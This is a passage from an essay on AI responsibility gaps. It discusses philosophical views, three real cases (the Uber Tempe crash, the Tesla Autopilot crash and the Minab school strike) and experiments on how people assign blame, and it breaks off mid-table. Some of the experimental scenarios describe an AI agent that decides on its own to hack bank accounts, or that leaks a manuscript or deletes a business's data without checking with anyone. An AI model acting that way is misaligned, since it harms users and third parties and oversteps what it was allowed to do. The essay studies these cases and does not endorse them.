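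Goetze says the driver is morally entangled with what happened. Entanglement arises when it is unclear where a person's own agency ends. Parents, for example, are entangled with what their young children do. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, the parents should apologise, make sure the cousin isn't hurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger might, they would have misunderstood something about being a parent.

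Goetze thinks computing professionals are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, decide what to reward and judge when the training is finished. He illustrates this with a story from a *New York Times* documentary. Paul Scharre, who led a sniper team in Afghanistan, recalls that the Taliban sent a small girl as a scout and she spotted his team. Scharre believes shooting her would have been legal. Nobody suggested it, but an autonomous drone might have fired.

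If it had, Goetze thinks, it would be hard to show that the developers, officers or politicians were to blame, but they would still owe the girl's family an apology, an explanation and, if possible, compensation. The developers should also change the system, or perhaps stop working for the military. The emergency line's engineers and managers would have similar duties. They should apologise to the man's family, explain how the system came to rank him so low, and find out whether it is missing other callers like him.

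These duties seem right, but Goetze's explanation of them is less convincing. He says entanglement is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity, which is why parents usually owe more for their children than citizens owe for their country. But an engineer who does her job only to pay the rent shouldn't owe the family less than a colleague who loves the work. What she did and what she can do now seem more relevant.

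Uncertainty about where someone's agency ends doesn't explain the lorry driver's case either. We know what he did and that it wasn't his fault, but his regret is still appropriate, seemingly just because he killed the child. This is closer to the outcome responsibility Floridi relies on when he holds everyone in a network responsible without fault.

Agent-regret also depends on knowing what happened. The lorry driver saw the child, but an engineer who wrote part of the ranking software two years earlier may never hear that the man died.

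### Facing the people who were harmed

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, think this kind of distance is the main problem. They call a lack of knowledge or control a red herring, because people often don't know why they acted and have less control over their choices than they think. They cite, among other evidence, experiments in which pictures or words that people don't consciously notice change their decisions, but acknowledge that researchers dispute whether such findings can be reproduced.

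Their example of a doctor who misses a diagnosis and can't say why is more persuasive. She is still responsible for the mistake. But this doesn't make knowledge irrelevant, because we expect a competent doctor to know what to look for.

Vallor and Vierkant argue that we hold people responsible largely to help them become more responsible. They compare responsible agency to mountain biking, a skill that people have to keep practising. The anger of someone you have harmed is part of this practice, because it can make you ashamed and more careful.

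This works only if the anger can affect you. When a patient sees a doctor, both are vulnerable, because his health is at stake and she could lose her confidence, reputation or income. Vallor and Vierkant ask us to imagine that the patient instead uploads his test results to an automated system for diagnosis, and a medical professional occasionally checks a sample of its diagnoses. If the diagnosis is wrong, the patient is harmed just as badly, but the professional has never met him. They call this a vulnerability gap.

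They think people can owe an apology, a remedy or a change in their behaviour even when they aren't to blame. If you borrow a friend's car and a passing driver damages it while it is safely parked, you should still tell your friend what happened and help her report it to the police.

The dispatcher on the emergency line spoke to the man, and his family may well be angry with her. The developer's engineers are far away. The service could require the engineers who approve updates to listen to recordings of calls that the system ranked too low, and to meet any families who want to. The engineers would owe the families answers and a serious effort to improve the system, and the meetings might also make them more careful.

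But being exposed to anger isn't evidence of fault. The dispatcher is the most exposed person on the line, yet she has one of the best excuses. Vulnerability is a good reason to bring engineers and managers closer to the people they affect, but we shouldn't use it to choose who is responsible.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven would rather make sure that someone can answer for a machine before anyone uses it. In 2018, they proposed two conditions for what they call meaningful human control:

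- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons for acting, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** what the system does can be traced to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do and knows that others may hold her responsible for it.

Meeting these conditions doesn't require anyone to control each action directly. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* applies the idea to cars.

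The ranking system fails the tracking condition if it ranks a call low because of a lawnmower in the background, since nobody thinks that is a reason to make someone wait. It fails the tracing condition if the manager who approved it didn't know it would keep learning, and the engineers who did know thought it was the manager's responsibility. Together they have the required understanding, but no one person has all of it.

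After the man's death, the person at the end of the trace would owe his family an account of what the system was meant to respond to and why it didn't. If she had known that background noise affected the ranking and kept using the system anyway, she would also be to blame. But the system could meet both conditions and still miss a heart attack with unusual symptoms, as a good doctor might. Someone would then have to answer for the death even though nobody was to blame for it.

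### Why someone might welcome a gap

Danaher, who had warned of a retribution gap, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some gaps are welcome. He reasons that people sometimes face tragic choices, in which they will fail someone with a strong claim whatever they do. For example, two callers might need the only free ambulance, and either could die without it.

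Danaher thinks people cope with such choices in three ways. They persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, they pass it to somebody else, or they make it and live with the consequences. He calls the third responsibilisation. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* extends it to medical decisions that people have to make using an AI system they can't understand, and recommends that they share the responsibility.

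Passing a tragic choice to another person only moves the burden to them. Danaher argues that delegating the choice to a machine can reduce the overall burden, because a machine doesn't feel guilty. The dispatcher would benefit the most because she wouldn't have to live with having left someone to die, which matters a lot to someone who might otherwise face such choices every week.

But somebody still has to decide how the machine will choose. If the managers tell it to favour whichever caller is more likely to survive, they have made the tragic choice for every future pair of callers. Filler similarly argues that military commanders can't escape tragedy by using AI or by refusing to use it.

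Danaher could reply that choosing a rule in advance is easier than choosing between two frightened people on the phone, and fairer, because the managers don't know whom the rule will hurt. This is a good argument for having a rule, but the managers can defend the rule they chose, so the dispatcher gets her relief without a responsibility gap. There is more of a gap if nobody chose the rule and the system learned it from old calls, but that would be a bad way to decide who gets the ambulance, even if it spared everyone distress.

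Danaher's argument is about tragic choices, so it doesn't apply to the caller's death unless somebody else needed the ambulance just as urgently. The man was having a heart attack and should have been near the top of the list, so the system made a mistake.

Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring made a broader argument in 2023 that it can be bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing, even if she never feels guilty about it. They argue that this gives us a reason, though not a decisive one, to let machines make decisions where people are likely to do wrong. A nurse who carelessly ignored the man's symptoms would have been responsible for his death, but no nurse can be responsible in that way once the system ranks the calls.

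Avoiding responsibility for a wrong can count as a benefit, because most people would rather not have killed someone through carelessness, even if they never found out. But if being responsible for a wrong makes someone's life go worse, being responsible for saving a life presumably makes it go better. The nurses ranked 970 of every 1,000 heart attacks high enough, and automation also takes away the credit for those.

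A serious wrong might outweigh many routine successes. But the benefit of automation also depends on how often the nurses would have done wrong, and an honest mistake isn't wrongdoing. If only three of their 30 mistakes were careless, automation would save three nurses from being responsible for a wrong.

### What the victims lose

When we accept a gap, the people who would otherwise be responsible benefit, and the victims may lose someone to hold responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that even if such gaps exist, they may do less damage than people fear. They consider two purposes of holding people responsible, preventing further harm and affirming the victim's dignity, and think both can be achieved without it.

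Repairing the machine may be enough to prevent further harm. If an algorithm ignores all cover letters from women, a programmer may be able to fix it, and nobody has to be punished. But someone has to notice the fault first, and on the emergency line, a death caused by a bad ranking can look like any other death from a heart attack. Unless somebody has a duty to check the rankings afterwards, the system could go on making the same mistake for years.

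On dignity, Lauwaert and Oimann suggest that a funeral can affirm a dead soldier's worth even if nobody is responsible for his death. But people who die of old age also have funerals, so a funeral would show that the caller's life mattered, not that the emergency line had failed him. A public apology would show the failure better, and somebody would have to make it. Lauwaert and Oimann claim only that prevention and respect aren't enough to make a gap a moral tragedy, not that a gap is never a problem.

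The family could still object that nobody has given them an answer. The claim to reasons that Coeckelbergh defends doesn't depend on anyone being at fault, so we can accept a gap in blame without accepting a gap in answerability. Before installing the system, the service could name a senior manager to answer for the system's mistakes. She would owe the man's family an explanation and would later have to tell them what the service had changed.

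This wouldn't satisfy relatives who want someone punished. Champagne and Tonkens think some fair retribution is better than none, and would let the family have it if the manager had agreed to it beforehand. But if she had taken every reasonable precaution, punishing her would only harm another innocent person.

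## Whether people had enough knowledge and control: evidence from real cases

Philosophers who would accept a responsibility gap, or ask someone to volunteer to fill it, usually start from a case in which everybody took reasonable care. How often such cases occur is a factual question. People who believe in gaps expect to find harms that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, while sceptics expect to find that somebody earlier in the process could have foreseen and prevented the harm.

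Investigators, courts and journalists have documented three cases in enough detail to compare them. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot caused a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, and an American missile hit a school in Iran in February 2026. In each case, we can ask what the machine did, who could have foreseen it, who could have stepped in, and who has had to answer for it.

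### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot with no crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber paid to sit in the driver's seat and take over if the system failed, looked up about a second before the impact.

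The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its label for her kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time the label changed, the system ignored where she had been before, so it never identified that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

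The system detected that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such emergencies, in case the alarm was false or the driver took over. After that, it would brake as hard as it could only if this would prevent the crash, not to make the impact less severe. By then it was too late to prevent the crash.

Probably nobody at Uber could have predicted which labels the system would give this particular woman, which resembles the unpredictability that worries Matthias. But any developer expects an experimental system to mislabel things, and Uber decided what the car would do when the labels changed. Uber also had reason to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its test drivers told investigators that they sometimes met such pedestrians, and the drivers' training covered them.

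Uber had also removed several safeguards. It disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash in which Herzberg walked at slightly different speeds and angles. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results may be optimistic. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's emergency braking on, which suggests that it could have done so earlier.

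About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed its test drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Uber had no company safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

None of this excuses Vasquez. She spent about a third of the drive looking down. According to the NTSB, she was looking towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program on her work phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

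The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, so these findings don't mean that Vasquez was more at fault than Uber.

The courts never weighed Uber's responsibility against Vasquez's. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, as Meyer (2019) reported in *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because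 it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor said that she had "one job and one job only". Both can be right, because Vasquez's failure to watch the road doesn't excuse Uber for having so little in place to protect people when a driver failed.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people may blame a human for what an automated system did, even though that person had limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to absorb the force and protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology instead of the person.

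University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* explains that this can happen by accident or on purpose, partly because control has spread over many people while the law and our intuitions still focus on individuals. Memex's *Moral crumple zones* applies the idea to Vasquez, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the pilots of an Air France plane.

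Vasquez only partly fits the description. She had little control over how the car detected pedestrians, but she had a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time to stop, so it was fair to blame her. It seems unfair, though, that she was the only one to get a criminal record, when people with more power had made it likely that an inattentive driver would kill someone.

The dispatcher in the emergency-call case would be a better example, because she had only seconds to decide and no way to check the ranking. If the hospital service disciplined her for following the ranking, it would be blaming her for something she could hardly have prevented.

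A moral crumple zone can also hide a responsibility gap. Clearing the dispatcher wouldn't show that the developer or the managers were at fault, since they might have good excuses too. But if everyone is satisfied with blaming her, nobody will find out whether the developer and the managers had such excuses.

### How well people supervise machines

Whether it is fair to blame a machine's supervisor depends partly on whether people can do the job. The NTSB reviewed the research and concluded that humans are "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures. People tend to stop checking a machine that usually works, which psychologists call automation complacency. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and plane crashes, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship.

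Supervisors become more complacent as machines become more reliable, because people are worse at noticing rare failures. Suppose a machine makes 100 dangerous mistakes in 10,000 tasks, and its supervisor catches 90 of them. An improved version makes only 10 mistakes in as many tasks, but she has come to trust it and catches 4. Uncaught mistakes fall from 10 to 6, so the public is safer. But she now misses 60% of the machine's mistakes instead of 10%, and she will look negligent each time she misses one.

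The record of Vasquez's drive fits this pattern. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. On her first lap that night, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg, and nothing happened. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Uber had never reprimanded her, and had rewarded her for her performance a few months earlier. One driver's behavior on one night doesn't show how attentive most test drivers were.

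These findings partly excuse a supervisor whose attention drifts, because few people could stay attentive for hours at a time. They also make her lapse easier for her employer to foresee, so the employer has less excuse for failing to guard against it. The NTSB concluded that Uber hadn't adequately recognised the risk of complacency or done enough to control it. After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

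The excuse is only partial. The NTSB described Vasquez's long glance as both deliberate distraction and a failure to do her main job, but it also considered prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. A driver who had put her phone away and daydreamed would have a much better excuse than one who had a television show playing, but Uber would be equally to blame in either case.

Most of this research is about people watching a machine continuously. Someone who approves a machine's recommendations one at a time, as the dispatcher does, has a clearer moment to object, though she may not know when she should.

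### The Tesla driver who dropped his phone

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla with Autopilot on. Despite its name, Autopilot only assists the driver. It can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, McGee was on a call with an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck the two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

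According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it gave no audible warning of them and never used its emergency brakes. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing it also turned off the emergency braking.

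McGee knew a lot about the danger. He accepted that the car couldn't detect stop signs reliably enough to stop at them, and that watching the road was his job. But he thought the car would stop for a parked car.

Tesla knew a lot too. It stated in its manual that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet it let drivers turn the system on elsewhere. It also had a record of McGee's inattention. A driver who keeps ignoring warnings gets a "strikeout", which turns Autopilot off, but he can turn it back on by shifting the car into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash.

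In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame and that it owed no punitive damages because it had shown no "reckless disregard for human life", according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Upholds $243M Verdict against Tesla in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. By awarding punitive damages, the jury judged Tesla's conduct as well as deciding who should pay.

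Judge Beth Bloom had explained before the trial why McGee's admissions didn't settle the matter. She said he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, so a jury could find that the system's defects were a substantial factor in it (Stempel, 2025). She upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

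In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber argues that only the driver was to blame and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash. The victims' lawyers said that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. According to the Chamber, none of these features was standard at the time, and the last might have made cars brake for hazards that weren't there. The Chamber also thinks drivers don't need to be warned that looking for a phone at 62 mph is dangerous.

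The point about standards is partly persuasive, because the knowledge condition concerns what Tesla should have known in 2019, not what engineers know now. But an expert for the victims said that making drivers wait longer to turn Autopilot back on after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. This change didn't need new technology, because Tesla already recorded strikeouts and turned Autopilot off after each one.

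A better argument for Tesla is that McGee might have crashed anyway. The victims' own experts accepted that he could have been just as distracted without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. If he would have crashed without Autopilot, Tesla may have been careless without causing this death, like managers who cancel a safety test that wouldn't have found the fault. Nobody can be certain what McGee would have done, but he said he expected the car to protect him, which makes it more likely that he would have been careful without Autopilot.

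Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. But over the previous three months, Tesla could have changed the rules for every driver who kept getting strikeouts. Sceptics about responsibility gaps likewise trace a harm back to an earlier decision, which in this case leads to the company as well as the driver.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, according to the Associated Press (2026). The number of deaths is uncertain. A United Nations mission counted 157, while Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 adults died.

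The US government has said little officially. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said he would accept the results of the Pentagon's investigation, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. In May, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

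Most of what we know about the cause comes from unnamed officials. They told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial inquiry pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an error in the intelligence behind the target list. Other sources said that the military had used old data and believed the site was an Iranian naval base. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Another official said in a CNN report carried by KEYT that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

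The role of AI is less clear. The US military uses an AI-based system called Maven to help find and select targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that the Pentagon's reviewers blamed a combination of flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Erfan's headline mentions only AI, although too much reliance on it was just one of the reported causes.

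The companies haven't accepted any blame. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly worked with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

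The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but if an officer had a long list of targets and little time, approving each one might have been a formality. The officer would then be in much the same position as the dispatcher, and blaming the officer alone could create another moral crumple zone.

Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". He said targeters often start with old images but are supposed to do more work before anyone attacks. There may have been fewer people to do that work. According to a WHYY broadcast, a US official said that cuts had reduced the Pentagon's office for preventing civilian casualties by 90%.

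Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was right less than 30% of the time. Those figures are old, and Maven may have improved a lot since then, but anyone who knew them had a reason not to let it replace the analysts' checks.

If CNN's sources are right, the warning was in the software and people with the power to act on it chose not to, so this isn't a responsibility gap. If Bloomberg's sources are right, somebody also decided to rely on AI for checks that people used to make. In both accounts, the important mistakes were human and foreseeable.

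It may still be hard to say who made them. One person may have failed to update a file years earlier, another may have cut the staff who would have noticed, and a third may have approved the target in good faith. This is the problem of many hands, and AI adds another participant. But it is too early to say that the blame can't be divided, because the people who have read the findings haven't published them. The families in Minab have not received an explanation that somebody could give them.

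Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The added AI checks could help if the software finds old data that people would have missed, but they would help much less if the software has already flagged the problem, as CNN's sources say happened here.

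### How many of these cases are gaps

In each of the three cases, somebody seems to have had enough knowledge and control to be blamed, though not always the person who has been held to account. So none of them is a clear example of a responsibility gap.

| Case | Who was apparently negligent | Who has had to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Vasquez and Uber | Vasquez has a criminal conviction. Uber settled and faced no charges. |
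| Key Largo | McGee and Tesla | McGee settled. Tesla is appealing against a $243 million verdict. |
| Minab | Officials who ignored warnings or cut back checks, if the reports are right | Nobody, publicly |

In Tempe and Key Largo, both a person and a company were negligent. In Tempe, the person also received too much of the blame. Minab is probably a case of negligence too, but that judgement depends on unnamed sources and could change when the Pentagon releases its findings.

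Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could object that these machines weren't the kind Matthias had in mind. The failures in Tempe came mostly from rules Uber's engineers had chosen, and Autopilot did roughly what Tesla had designed it to do. The objection is fair, and it also shows how much has to go right before a gap can appear. Uber could have left Volvo's automatic braking on, programmed the system to expect people to cross anywhere, and kept two employees in the car, both watching the road. Even then, the car might have hit Herzberg at low speed, as it did in three of Volvo's 20 simulations. If that collision had killed her, there might have been nobody to blame.

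We also can't infer from three cases how common gaps are, especially when two of them led to court cases. Lawyers look for a defendant who did something wrong, so a harm that was nobody's fault is less likely to reach a court. Settlements bias the sample in the other direction, because they remove some of the cases in which a company has the most to lose. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement in the Benavides case, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Electrek reports that since the verdict, Tesla has repeatedly settled fatal cases before a jury could hear them.

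Publicity also affects which failures get investigated. A car crash or a missile strike leaves obvious victims, and investigators who spend months on one will usually find something that somebody should have done differently. If a system ranks a call to an emergency line badly, nobody may ever investigate, because the resulting death can look like any other.

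## How people assign blame when a machine decides: the experiments

Real accidents differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why people blame the driver in one and the company in another. In an experiment, researchers can describe the same death to hundreds of people and change only who was driving. The answers are relevant to the dispute about responsibility gaps because part of that dispute is about what people will do. Danaher's retribution gap, for example, arises only if people still want to punish someone when nobody is culpable. The answers can't establish who deserves blame, because most people could be wrong about that.

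### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) asked Americans to read about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a second driver who should step in if the main driver makes a mistake. Either driver can be a person or a machine.

In some versions, the main driver steers correctly and the second driver wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. Participants then blamed the second driver, and it made little difference whether that driver was a person or a machine. In other versions, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second driver does nothing, so both make a mistake. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average ratings for these cases from a study of 786 people.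 The ratings are on a 100-point scale and combine blame with how far each driver caused the death.

| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

A person who shared the car with a machine got about as much blame as one who shared it with another person, but the machine got much less blame when it shared the car with a person. Most of the machine's lost blame disappeared rather than shifting to the person, so the result doesn't quite match Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the human absorbs the machine's blame. In a second study, a fully automated car that hit a pedestrian got as much blame as a person driving alone (76 each).

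If people judge the emergency-call case in the same way, they will blame the dispatcher more than the ranking system, despite her good excuse.

The size of the effect varied a lot. Participants blamed the person about 17 points more than the machine in the first study and 11 points more when they read realistic newspaper articles. The best sample, which was nationally representative and included 2,000 people, produced one of the smallest differences, at less than 3 points.

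Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient with car makers. The Key Largo jury did find the driver more responsible than Tesla, but it also awarded punitive damages against the company. Those jurors had heard about Tesla's earlier decisions, whereas people in the experiments read only a short description of an invented crash.

### When people blame the machine itself

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart told 347 Americans about Jarvis, a robot that manages a company's potato fields. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser despite a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater. In the simplest version, it has concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more advanced Jarvis has those concepts, can hold a conversation, and forms theories about what people are thinking. The most advanced also has something like emotions, such as "distress",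 which it learns from having a low battery.

Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and were less inclined to say it knew about the risk. The emotions made no difference. People therefore seem to apply something like the knowledge condition to robots. Kneer and Stuart think understanding human minds is the important step, but the second robot also gained language and the concept of pollution, so any of these could explain the result.

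They also conclude that people shift blame from the company to the robot as the robot becomes more sophisticated, but the evidence for this is weaker. The robot's abilities explained about 13% of the variation in blame for the robot but less than 2% for the company, and the result for the company just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants did think it was clearly more wrong for the company to use the simplest robot, but that is reasonable, since giving fertiliser to a robot with no concept of pollution is more reckless.

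In an earlier experiment, Kneer and Stuart tested whether people mean it literally when they say that a machine knows something. Participants could answer that the machine merely "knew" it, in scare quotes, but most didn't. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Kneer and Stuart reported that people blamed a robot somewhat less than a human or a company for the same decision. Oddly, people blamed the robot less when its decision caused harm than when it didn't.

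Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied an AI agent that hacks bank accounts. They varied how much the agent decided for itself, and in some versions they swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. Participants in Britain and the United States, usually between 50 and 90 for each version, rated the blame on separate scales from 0 to 100:

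| What happened | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The person told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided by itself to seek money and hack banks | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the person to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told the person to make money, and the person chose to hack banks | 94 | 25 |

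An AI that followed an order to hack received a blame rating of 47, while a person who followed the same order received 87. Participants still blamed the AI, which they wouldn't have done if they saw it as a mere tool. They also put quite a lot of blame on the person who had only asked the AI to make money.

Carro and Lagnado then added a developer who had skipped the security tests. This reduced blame for the user but hardly changed blame for the AI. In another version, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. A company might therefore change who gets the blame just by describing its system differently.

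### Punishment that people don't expect to work

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans about an offence committed in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a person. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants rated their desire to punish at 2.41 for the person and 1.42 for the machines, even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done (0.54).

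They also doubted that punishing a machine would achieve much. On a five-point scale centred on zero, their average rating was −0.75 for deterring the machine from future offences and −0.89 for achieving retribution. They opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need in order to pay a fine. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to be demographically representative, had similar results.

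Lima and colleagues call it a contradiction that people want to punish machines but don't expect the punishment to work. Averaging different people's answers may explain some of this, because participants who expected punishment to work tended to want more of it, and many wanted none. But these correlations were modest, and Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted to punish the machine even though they didn't expect it to work.

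People may have meant something like "reprogram" by "punish", but that probably isn't the main explanation. Participants did think machines could learn from their offences, but those who were most confident of this weren't any keener on punishment.

These results support Danaher's prediction that people will want to punish someone when a robot does wrong, but they don't show that the robot deserves punishment. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, the philosopher Kraaijeveld questions whether we can infer what is justified from what people feel, and thinks people could learn to control their desire for retribution.

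It is also unclear whether punishing someone else would satisfy people. Lima and colleagues' participants thought that manufacturers, supervisors and others connected with the machine deserved punishment too, but Lima and colleagues leave the question of satisfaction to future research. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) argues that punishing developers or users won't necessarily give people the satisfaction they would get from punishing the AI. If people were content to see a careless manufacturer punished, there would be a retribution gap only where nobody had been careless.

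### A war crime in three countries

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers into an experiment. The 307 participants were in the United States (103), Japan (87) and Germany (117). They read a story in which General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. For some participants the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and for the others it was EMEX2, an AI system that makes its own decisions.

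Participants were willing to hold a machine morally responsible, though Sparrow had expected people to "baulk" at the idea. EMEX2's average rating was above the midpoint of a seven-point scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the midpoint in Japan. Participants in all three countries held it less responsible than Woods, with the largest difference in Germany.

Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent EMEX2 than when he had sent Woods, so the average responsibility assigned to the general and the pilot was about the same in both versions. Kneer and Christen take this as evidence for a retribution gap, because people still assigned plenty of responsibility when the pilot was a machine.

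But they asked participants about moral responsibility, not punishment. A sceptic about responsibility gaps could also say that participants were right to trace the crime to the general. Some may have assumed that he hadn't tested EMEX2 properly. To test Danaher's idea better, researchers could stress that the general had taken every reasonable precaution, then ask participants whether anyone should be punished. They should also use more than one story.

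### Where the blame goes when the machine can't take it

A court can't make an AI system pay damages, so jurors who blame the system have to assign that blame to another party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each. An AI system leaked a manuscript in one case and deleted a business's data in another. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself.

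About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One of them mostly blamed the AI for the lost data because it had acted "without checking with anyone first". Nguyen and colleagues then explained that the AI wasn't a legal person and couldn't be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Three jurors had started with the same division in the manuscript case but changed it in different ways:

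| | Victim | User | Company | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer from all three | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
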